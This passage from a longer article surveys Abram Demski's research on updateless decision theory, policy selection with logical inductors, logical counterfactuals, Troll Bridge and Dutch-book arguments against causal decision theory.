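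The method's weakness is that its answer depends on the choice of sequence. If the sequence contains only the digits for which Omega asks for money, paying loses $100 on average and the agent refuses, though it faces exactly the same situation. Demski thought that the sequence played the role of a prior, and that he might be uneasy mainly because he was used to arbitrary priors but not to arbitrary sequences. The method also ignores any early decision whose effects last forever.

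In November he published *The Happy Dance Problem*, whose ideas he credited mainly to Garrabrant. It shows that updateless reasoning is hard to define even for ordinary uncertainty. In its example, an agent may receive $1,000. If it does, it can do a happy dance, but it finds the embarrassment as bad as losing $100, so it obviously should not dance. The agent thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of getting no money, 40 per cent of getting the money and dancing, and 10 per cent of getting the money and not dancing.

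To compare policies, the agent has to condition on each of them, and suppose it reads each as an ordinary logical implication. Conditioning on "dance if you get the money" rules out only the 10 per cent case, which leaves a 0.4/0.9 chance of $900, for an expected value of $400. Conditioning on "don't dance if you get the money" rules out the 40 per cent case, which leaves a 0.1/0.6 chance of $1,000, for an expected value of about $167. The agent dances, because refusing seems to make the money less likely. The troll's implications lowered a mathematician's confidence in the same way.

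An earlier proposal set the probability of dancing given the money to 0 or 1 and left the probability of the money alone. This gives the right values, $450 for dancing and $500 for not dancing, but it fails in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the policy does affect whether the money is there. To address this, Garrabrant used statements about what the agent's code would do if it saw the money, which are true or false even if no money appears. Such a statement is independent of the money in the happy dance problem but not in Newcomb's problem, because there Omega has examined the code. Demski admitted it was unclear where an agent would get its beliefs about this connection. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), commented that his original version had already used statements of this sort and asked what the new notation added.

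Another commenter objected that an updateless agent would never dance, so it should not expect to. Demski later agreed that this was a serious problem with his numbers, but other numbers avoid it. If the agent is certain that it would dance, the policy of not dancing seems to rule out the money, so it dances, as it expected.

### Choosing a policy with an early market

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, dated 1 December 2017, took a more direct approach. An agent cannot remove knowledge from a logical inductor, but it can stop the inductor early and consult it before it has learned very much. The method has four steps.

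1. Run the inductor for a short time f(n), where f(n) is far smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n).
2. Use the prices at that time to choose a policy, which is a program that takes a later set of prices and returns an action.
3. Run the inductor on to time n.
4. Give the later prices to the policy and take the action it returns.

Let Pₙ be the market's prices at time n, Πₙ the set of available policies, and m = f(n). Then

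bestₙ = argmax over p in Πₙ of Eₘ( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )

policyₙ = a random member of Πₙ if exploring, otherwise bestₙ

A(n) = policyₙ(Pₙ)

The first line contains U(x), not U(n), because a market that has run only to m may be too small to trade in sentences about n, so it has to choose a single policy for all the problems that share the same m. For example, if f(n) is the logarithm to base 2, rounded down, a market run for 20 steps chooses one policy to cover all the problems from about the millionth to the two-millionth. Demski thought this would do little harm, since the policy can look up the later prices for the actual problem.

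Exploration now applies to policies instead of actions. The agent occasionally tries every policy in the set, so a trader cannot keep a bad price in place with bets that are always void. The early market cannot predict the exploratory rounds, because Demski defines them in terms of its own prices so that any confident forecast would be wrong. But a predictor that runs for longer can work them out. In Newcomb's problem, such a predictor fills the box when the agent is about to one-box as an experiment, so the agent no longer learns that one-boxing pays nothing.

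The set of policies has to grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but it has to grow slowly. If it grew too fast, the market's estimates for most of the new policies would be poor, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be overrated. Suppose the estimates for the chosen policies were too high by δ on average. A trader could find all policies with estimates less than δ below the highest and profit by betting against them. So a logical inductor must correct the error, as long as the set grows slowly enough for a trader to carry out this search. Demski did not work out how slow that is, but thought it quite likely that some rate would work.

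### What the method solves

In the 5 and 10 problem the agent ends up taking the $10, since exploration keeps showing that policies which take it do better. Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin is nearly as simple, provided that the market at time f(n) can't yet compute the digit. If it prices "Omega will ask for money" at 50 cents, paying is worth $4,950 and refusing nothing, so it chooses a policy that pays. By time n the market knows the digit, but the policy is already in place and hands over the $100. The early market does not even have to be completely ignorant. If q is its probability that Omega will ask for money, paying is worth

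(1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100

which is positive until q reaches about 99 per cent.

The programmer can get the agent to pay up over more easily computed digits by making f grow more slowly, but the agent then takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski considered this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays up in these cases has to take crazier possibilities seriously. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. He also doubted that information divides neatly into what to use and what to ignore. A policy is more general, since it can respond to each piece of information in whatever way looked best beforehand.

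Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor runs the market only to time g(n), which is less than n, and fills the opaque box if it is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent can run the same calculation and see what the predictor did. An ordinary agent then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor may not be able to follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it learns how such agents behave, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

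A policy-selecting agent does better if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). The predictor can then repeat the whole calculation that selects the policy, while the market that selects it cannot yet determine what the predictor will do. At that stage, a policy of taking one box is correlated with a full box, which holds $1,000,000. The agent could even gain a little more by taking one box just over 95 per cent of the time and both boxes otherwise, in a pattern the predictor cannot foresee, because it would collect an extra $1,000 whenever it took both. If the predictor instead puts in money in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point adds $10,000, and the agent does best to take one box every time.

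In a variation, someone builds an agent but switches it on only if it would predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to not existing. Policy selection makes it plant them only if the early market does not yet reflect the agent's existence, but an agent whose axioms describe it could know from the start that it exists.

In XOR blackmail, a predictor sends the agent a letter about a rare disaster if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Suppose the disaster costs $1,000,000 and has a 1 per cent chance, and the payment is $1,000. An agent following EDT pays, because given the letter, paying means that there was no disaster. But an agent with this policy gets the letter in the 99 per cent of cases where there is no disaster, and so loses an extra $990 on average. The policy doesn't change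 the chance of disaster, so the policy selected using the early market is to refuse.

Demski argued for these results informally, as claims about where the agent ends up in the long run. He had only a guess about the prisoner's dilemma, which was that two such agents might each cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the market's probability that the other will cooperate. That would push both towards full cooperation. This is not an equilibrium, because either player would do better to cooperate slightly less, but he thought play might hover around it. He expected a very different outcome if the agents had different functions f. He was also fairly sure that policy selection fails on another problem, Troll Bridge.

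### The unsolved choice of f

Demski called policy selection "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though one that solved more problems than any other trick he knew of. The early market has to run long enough for its beliefs to become sensible, but not so long that it learns what the agent would do better to ignore. The theory does not specify where to stop, or guarantee that a suitable stopping point exists.

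The method also does little for reflective consistency, which an agent has if it would not choose to replace itself with an agent that decides differently. Demski conjectured that a chosen policy would seldom replace itself with another of similar speed, since it could use the inductor to predict what that policy would do and then do the same. But the policy is fixed once chosen, and he would have preferred an agent that could keep reconsidering its policy and remain consistent. He did not expect this approach to produce one.

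Christiano asked what policy selection added to "UDT2", an existing proposal for an updateless agent that decides for itself how long to think and then chooses a program as its policy. Demski could not name a problem on which UDT2 should do worse. Policy selection's advantage was that he could define it precisely, whereas UDT2 was only an idea. Policy selection was only "mostly updateless", and f determined how updateless it was.

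Years later the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked why the agent shouldn't go back one step further. It could run the inductor to f(f(n)) and let that very early market decide how to use the market at f(n), which would then choose the policy. Demski thought it better in principle to follow human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An AI that is too updateless might give control to beings we don't think exist, and one that is not updateless enough might miss chances to cooperate with similar agents elsewhere. Ngo's extra layer would still require a choice about how much the very early market should know, since it too could be too ignorant or too well informed for its task.

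### How updateless should an agent be?

By February 2018, in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski had come to think that the puzzles called for two different kinds of updatelessness. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that takes one box is itself richer. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a possible version of the agent that the paying agent no longer believes in, so the value of the deal depends entirely on the prior. Policy selection handles both, but Demski wondered whether a cleaner method might give firm guarantees for cases like Agent Simulates Predictor, so that only cases like counterfactual mugging would need messy compromises. As an example of the difficulty, he asked how many rules of thumb about prime numbers an agent should use before deciding whether the bet is a good one, if Omega's coin is whether some huge number is prime.

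A commenter objected that an agent should accept a chance today to become one that pays tomorrow, so any consistent agent must be fully updateless. He then tried to prove that an agent limited to short proofs would pay in a mugging where the coin's result takes a long proof to establish. The agent did pay, but only because it could not work out what would happen if it refused. To work that out, it would have to know that the coin was hard to compute, and an agent too weak to compute the coin is also too weak to prove that. Demski answered that a logical inductor does not need a proof because it could learn from experience that some calculations are hard, as cryptographers do.

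Demski was more pessimistic in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, from June 2019. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs, and he pointed out that they would at least have to reflect their own unreliability. Otherwise the agent may rely on them to commit to a poor policy instead of waiting.

Demski was more worried about what happens when several updateless agents meet. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, an updateless agent can commit to driving straight on, and an opponent that responds to this commitment will swerve. But two updateless agents both want to commit first. Demski described the result as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each has to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing an action, with less time and knowledge. They also can't rely on sharing a prior,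 since each has set aside the experience that might have brought their views together. He still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary facts, but he no longer thought so about logical ones, and he was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, published *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* on 8 February 2024, reversing the title of the 2017 post. It argues against the assumption that superintelligent AI systems will avoid conflict because they will be updateless. Soto doubted that a fully satisfactory form of updatelessness exists, or that it would do much for bargaining between agents. When he later joined the exchange with Ngo, he argued that no general solution for f is possible, because the agent needs a market that has learned enough but has not used knowledge the agent should be updateless about. To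 separate these two kinds of knowledge reliably, the agent would already have to know which information it wanted.

Demski looked for a middle way in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, published on 12 August 2024. He imagined Omega returning every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 every week. UDT pays forever, because the trade-off is the same each time. Demski expected many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if a digit of π was used as the coin.

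Several commenters were happy to go on paying, and Demski came to prefer his other example. An agent starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that it will find itself in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is *not* updateless. Even once it knows that it is on Earth, it follows the policy that looks best from its prior, so it refuses counterfactual muggings because the lizards would have rewarded that policy. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior contains many such worlds. One commenter replied that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel them out. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but did not expect everything to cancel.

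Another exchange in the comments shows how this could affect an AI meant to learn what people value. Suppose it is equally likely that people value rainbows or that they value puppies. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and one full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If the AI can find out which they value, its best policy is to provide that, which averages 95, against 50 for always making rainbows. UDT therefore learns as it should. But suppose that each set of values also covers what happens in the other possible universe, and counts it equally. Always making rainbows now scores 200 if people value rainbows and 0 otherwise, an average of 100. Providing what people value in each universe still averages 95, so the AI makes rainbows whatever it finds out.

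As a remedy, Demski proposed a requirement he named "Eventual Learning", under which the agent's prior may lag behind its knowledge but must eventually take in every observation. Policy selection already behaves rather like this for logical facts. Since f(n) keeps growing, the early market eventually computes any given digit of π, and the agent then stops paying Omega for it. The obvious objection is that an agent that will update later has a reason to rebuild itself now as one that won't. Demski answered that nobody had proved that UDT would leave itself unchanged either, and that an agent with a broad and foolish prior would probably have good reason to change. A commenter doubted that UDT would leave itself unchanged, because an agent's later decisions may be correlated with different things from its earlier ones. For example, a person programming an AI decides much as other people do,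 but a thousand years later the AI may decide more like other superintelligences. Demski thought any proof would need an assumption that excludes such cases, and the tiling results he and colleagues sketched in 2025 are a start on finding the right assumptions.

The proposal he was defending, *Open-minded updatelessness*, lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of possibilities it had never considered. However, in general, no such agent can both choose what is best from its earlier standpoint and be safe from opponents who exploit it by bringing new possibilities to its attention.

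*Who's Afraid of Acausal Trades* (2026), on bargains between agents that have no contact with each other, links to the 2017 post. Demski has moved from the choice of f to the choice of a prior. In *coherent care* he argues for UDT but sees a real disadvantage in requiring someone to supply the prior, including the mathematical truths it should contain. EDT needs only the agent's current beliefs, and CDT also needs some causal information. He suggests that the agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs so that it can revise both.

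## Logical counterfactuals and betting arguments for decision theory

Policy selection relies on a market whose prices do not yet reveal what the agent will do. An agent that already knows what it will do has a harder problem, because comparing its options means asking what would happen if it took each of them, including those it won't take. If the agent is a fixed algorithm that can read its own code, the statement "I take this option" is false for any option it won't take, and the agent may even be able to refute it. A theory of logical counterfactuals would specify what follows from supposing such a statement. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) had already presented logical counterfactuals and policy selection as two promising directions for research.

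### The agent inside the problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, contains the fullest statement of the difficulty, under the heading "Action counterfactuals". If an agent is certain it will not take an action, it gives that action a probability of zero, so its expected utility conditional on the action is zero divided by zero.

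Logic without probabilities does no better, because anything follows from a false statement. Suppose a program chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs. If it proves the statement S, "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing", it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If S were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. S would then be true, since its second half would be a conditional with a false premise. The program can prove this implication. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P. So the program, given enough time, proves S and takes the $5. Researchers call such a proof spurious.

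Some uncertainty about the hardware doesn't remove the problem. An agent that always goes left may think it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect going right to end badly. If it goes left for this reason alone, it has made a mistake. Random exploration can also mislead the agent, as it did in Newcomb's problem. An employer who can read the code of an agent applying to be a security guard might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but would never hire an agent that steals routinely.

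People looking at these problems from outside see the right answer at once. In a passage he added to the 2017 post on policy selection, Demski had suggested that this is because a designer can put different agents into a problem and compare the results, while the agent inside is already one particular program and can't swap itself for another. He therefore distrusted attempts to save CDT with a better notion of counterfactual, because theorists can use the word to bring in whatever they think the agent ought to believe.

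He proposed instead to condition from an earlier state, in which the agent's policy is still uncertain. There are many such states, one for each amount of computation, and they give different accounts of what depends on what. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the prices in a very early market may show no connection between the policy and the contents of the opaque box. A later market may give a high probability that the box is full if the agent one-boxes, and in an even later one, the contents of the box are already settled. Demski thought some of these accounts had most of the properties people want from counterfactuals, but that none was uniquely correct.

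*Embedded Agency* discusses the contrast under "Viewing the problem from outside". Anyone who states a problem with a gap where the agent goes has already largely defined the counterfactuals. But Demski and Garrabrant don't conclude that counterfactuals are merely invented, since intelligent agents do something when they decide, and nobody can yet say what it is. A person who knows he will take the $10 may think that he would have to be blind to take the $5, which is an odd prediction, but he still takes the $10.

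Under "Observation counterfactuals", the survey illustrates updatelessness with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, which his own payoffs lead him to do honestly, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high and she will lose $1 on it, an average loss of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. She should therefore commit to never showing her card before she looks at it. Updateless decision theory gives this answer, but it only makes sense if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

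### Which axioms can bets justify?

In two posts from 2017, Demski pointed out that the foundations of ordinary decision theory are circular. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard justification for maximising expected utility, assumes that the agent already has probabilities, while the standard Dutch book argument for the laws of probability assumes that the agent already maximises expected utility. He wanted to justify the laws of probability and expected utility maximisation together.

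The first post ranks the usual axioms by how well they are justified. Transitivity ranks highest, because breaking it leads to a guaranteed loss. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a penny for each swap and end up where he started. Under independence, if you prefer B to A, you should also prefer a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C. Demski found this intuitive but knew of no betting argument for it. A commenter supplied one, in which someone who breaks the rule pays a penny to have A in the gamble instead of B, then pays another penny to change A to B if the gamble comes out as A.

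Demski ranked completeness and continuity lowest, as assumptions needed mainly to make the theorems work. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

*Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* tries to derive as much as possible from bets. A bookie gives the agent a starting position and offers it a series of swaps. The bookie then tests whether certain statements are true, which settles any contracts the agent holds. The game is a generalised Dutch book if the agent never ends up better off than if it had kept its starting position, and ends up worse off in at least one possible course of the game.

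For example, suppose an agent slightly prefers a holiday in France to one in Spain, but likes "France or Spain" better than either. It will pay the bookie to swap France for the unspecified holiday. The bookie then finds out which country it is, and in both cases the agent would rather have kept France and its money. To avoid such losses, the agent must value "A or B" no higher than the better of the two and, by a similar argument, no lower than the worse. This condition is the central axiom of Jeffrey's evidential decision theory. Demski proves that an agent is immune to these games if and only if it has transitive preferences, obeys the laws of probability and maximises expected utility.

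The justification does not cover continuity. Probabilities and utilities may be infinitely small or large, because a bookie can't exploit an agent merely for caring infinitely more about one thing than another. Completeness is assumed, on the grounds that an agent has to choose something.

Garrabrant had been sceptical of the project because he thought researchers already understood expected utility well, and that the hard questions concerned agents that are part of their world. Demski had hoped the project might eventually lead to a theory for logically uncertain agents that stays consistent over time without a setting like f. He conceded that the result supported Garrabrant, since infinitesimals are only a small generalisation. He also worried that he had needed too many assumptions about imaginary money, and that he had required the agent to ignore offers it had already accepted. An agent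 that remembered them could stop trading once it noticed the trick. Still, he called the result the nicest justification of EDT he knew.

### Troll Bridge

EDT fails in a problem that Eisenstat devised. A traveller can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version in Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), the traveller is an agent reasoning with Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Crossing is worth +10 if the bridge holds and −10 if it blows up, and the stream is worth 0. The agent looks for proofs of what each action yields and takes the action with the highest proven utility. It can then reason as follows.

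1. Suppose that I cross, and that PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. I would not cross because of that proof, so PA must also prove that crossing yields +10 or 0.
3. PA therefore proves contradictory things about what I do, and is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. This shows that if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing really yields −10.
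6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent can also prove that the stream yields 0, so it takes the stream.

The choice not to cross is understandable in an agent that acts only on proof, since PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Demski objected to the agent's reasoning because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion when it ought to be unsure, and because it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

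In the probabilistic version, the choice itself is wrong. The agent maximises expected utility but follows a "chicken rule", which makes it take any action it gives zero probability. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent thought an explosion 1 per cent likely, it should value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it concludes from a similar proof that crossing yields −10. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion took away only a millionth of a point.

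Agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs like the one about the $5. Epsilon-exploration serves a similar purpose, but a troll can punish exploration too. Demski described an exploring agent with a logical inductor that crosses the troll's bridge safely for a long time, receiving +10 each time, until it finds the proof that crossing is bad and stops.

Policy selection has the same problem. A slower f helps in counterfactual mugging because each new digit of π can be too hard for the early market to compute. But the argument in Troll Bridge is the same for every sufficiently large n, so the early market has to find it only once. If this took the market 1,000 steps and f were the logarithm to base 2, the agent would stop crossing at around problem number 2^1000. With any f that keeps growing, the agent eventually stops crossing. Demski had only a proof sketch for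 this, and Christiano doubted it and suggested checking the case where a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial wealth favoured crossing. The reply was that even this trader would be eliminated if prices jump to 100 per cent as soon as the market finds a proof.

Demski came to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", because the agent refuses to cross lest crossing be a sign that it is inconsistent. One commenter thought the refusal was sane, since an agent that crosses must have proved itself consistent, and only an inconsistent agent can do that. Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees that giving up his queen forces checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only poor players give up their queens, and a poor player would bungle the rest.

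After a long exchange, he conceded that it can be sensible to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad. He still rejected circular reasoning, in which the move looks bad *only* because the player expects to make mistakes after it. He also admitted that the proof-based agent might not reason this way. The probabilistic agent is a better example of circular reasoning, because it could take a calculated risk and has no independent reason to expect an explosion.

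Another objection was that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that can find only finitely many proofs. Demski writes that the agent only needs to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find the relevant one, but he left out the proof for logical inductors. The argument is therefore more secure for idealised agents that know all logical truths than for realistic ones.

### Dutch books against causal decision theory

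Troll Bridge counts against EDT, but Demski also argued against departing from it. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, from January 2019, uses the Death in Damascus puzzle. A man can stay in the city or flee, and Death, who predicts him reliably, will be waiting wherever he goes. CDT treats Death's location as already fixed, so a man who has no idea where Death is gives himself a 50 per cent chance of survival.

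A bookie offers him a bet as he chooses. It costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. He values it at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5 and accepts. Once he has acted, he takes his choice as evidence and expects to die. The bookie now offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts this too. If he survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, and if he dies, neither is made, so he loses 0.5 either way.

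A commenter replied that this might work only for Death in Damascus. In the cosmic ray problem, the bookie would have to make going right attractive enough for the agent to do it. Going right would then no longer be a sign of damage, so the bookie would have no discrepancy to exploit. Demski solved this by making the bets very small and offering the first one before the decision. In *When is CDT Dutch bookable* he asked other researchers what assumptions a general theorem would need, and in October 2020 he published a more rigorous version of the argument. It covers any theory that uses counterfactuals to evaluate actions, whether or not those counterfactuals are based on physical causes.

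Suppose, for example, that an agent faces Newcomb's problem, again with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. The agent has not yet worked out what it will do and gives each option a probability of one half. The opaque box is then full with probability one half, so CDT values taking one box at $500,000, while EDT values it at $990,000.

Before the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a contract for $2. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays it $50 if the box is full and costs it $50 if the box is empty. If the agent takes both boxes, the contract is void. The agent is not yet choosing between the boxes, so it uses ordinary conditional probabilities and values the contract at

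0.5 × (0.99 × $50 − 0.01 × $50) = $24.50

and buys it. Then, as part of the choice itself, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for $1. When the agent considers taking one box, CDT tells it to treat the contents as fixed, with an even chance of being full, so the contract is worth nothing. When it considers taking both, the contract is void. It sells either way and has lost $1 for certain. An agent following EDT would value the contract at $49 if it took one box, and would keep it.

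The main objection is that a CDT agent may be certain that it will take both boxes, in which case it won't pay anything for the contract. Demski accepted that the argument doesn't apply to actions with zero probability, and that the less likely an action is, the less the bookie can win. But he thought realistic agents are rarely certain of their choices in advance. A logical inductor, for instance, usually can't predict exactly which action its own later prices will favour.

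A commenter answered that it matters where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the agent takes one box only as a random experiment. When it deliberately takes both boxes, it sells back a contract that is void anyway. When it explores, it isn't choosing, so it doesn't sell, and it therefore has no guaranteed loss. Demski replied that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including those that explore, and here it advises them to accept the Dutch book. He pointed out that defenders of CDT need this broad view of what a decision theory is for, since they use the smoking lesion against EDT even though neither theory's followers could easily end up in it. This is a good reply to those defenders, but someone who judges a decision theory only by how its own followers fare can reject the reply.

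Some objected that the agent might have good reason to change its mind between the two offers. Demski answered that the agent learns nothing between them, and that if it will want to sell no matter what it decides, it shouldn't have bought. Others thought that betting on its own action might influence what the agent does. He replied that the stakes can be tiny and that ordinary Dutch book arguments also ignore such effects, but admitted that this wasn't completely convincing.

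*Extracting money from causal decision theorists*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, gives a related argument. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not choose, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. A buyer who picks a box finds money in it only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. But at least one box always contains money, so a buyer following CDT must give one of them at least a 50 per cent chance of containing money. He expects to gain at least 50 cents from that box, so he buys it. The argument involves only one decision, so the buyer doesn't have to reverse an earlier bet.

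### Counterfactuals that match conditional probabilities

The bets suggest that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, but Troll Bridge shows that an agent that simply uses its conditional expectations can go wrong. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski proposed that the two should agree in practice, but that the agent should not calculate one from the other.

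He arrived at this by combining two views. Eisenstat had regarded counterfactuals as subjective, much as probabilities are for a Bayesian, so theorists should look for rules that make a set of counterfactual beliefs coherent rather than for the one correct set. The weakest version requires little more than that counterfactuals about what actually happens be accurate. An agent that follows it can cross the bridge, but it can also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and lose to the bookie. Eisenstat eventually accepted the Dutch book argument. In the other view, which Demski saw as the idea behind EDT, an agent should reason about an action as if it had just learned that it would take it. Such an agent does not lose to the bookie, but it fails to cross the bridge. Demski thought that Jessica Taylor's "counterfactual nonrealism" combined the two views, and was surprised that she considered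 them so close.

Suppose an agent following his proposal has a counterfactual expectation of +10 for crossing and 0 for the stream. Suppose also, as the proof does, that PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would fall, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at +10. It would then cross because crossing looked good, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get +10. Löb's theorem would not apply, because a proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation also stays at +10. The two expectations differ only in a case that never arises, so the bookie cannot exploit the difference.

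A troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski argued that this troll would just be punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT. EDT agents don't cross either, so nobody could get across and the agent wouldn't be missing a better choice.

The proposal still needs a reason for the two expectations to agree. Demski hoped the agent could learn this, but Newcomb's problem shows a difficulty. Suppose the small box holds $1, the big one may hold $10 and the predictor is perfect. Some traders think the contents are fixed and that taking both boxes always yields $1 more. Others expect $10 from taking only the big box and $1 from taking both. If the agent takes only the big box and gets $10, the first group concludes the agent would have got $11 by taking both. Nothing tests this, so if the first group dominates the market, the second group loses its bets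 on the untaken option even though its prediction is right.

Ordinary conditional bets avoid this, because the market refunds them if the agent doesn't take the action. But their prices respond to proofs about what an action implies, so the troll's argument works again. Demski wanted refundable bets whose prices don't have to respond to such proofs. This would mean giving up the usual formula for conditional probability, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), and he had not worked out how to do it.

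He also considered letting the agent's beliefs follow logic a little less strictly, which can block the troll's proof. But he found this unprincipled, because an agent that improved its reasoning would then make worse decisions. Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the more common spurious proofs. The remaining possibility, which he had mentioned in 2019, was that Troll Bridge is too hard and agents have to stay vulnerable to it.

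One commenter suspected that the problem arises only for agents that use strict logic, which no real agent could apply to its often inconsistent beliefs about the world. Demski replied that the proof-based agent is only a model, and that the same problem affects probabilistic agents whose expectations respect logic. He granted that an agent trained by trial and error might cross without difficulty, but said this would not explain how an agent that does reason logically should think about the bridge. Another commenter asked why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent if nobody can make those trades. Demski accepted this as a weakness, and defended Dutch book arguments mainly by their record of leading to principles that are attractive for other reasons.

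Demski thought his proposal would settle the question of action counterfactuals if the mathematics worked out. It would not settle updatelessness about logical facts or dealings between several agents. He also expected agents with the weakest rules for counterfactuals to want to rewrite themselves when they faced problems like Newcomb's, and hoped to show that agents following his proposal would not. Löb's theorem had been a serious obstacle to earlier work on tiling, because that work required agents to prove that their actions met some standard. Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Demski and colleagues note in their 2025 paper.
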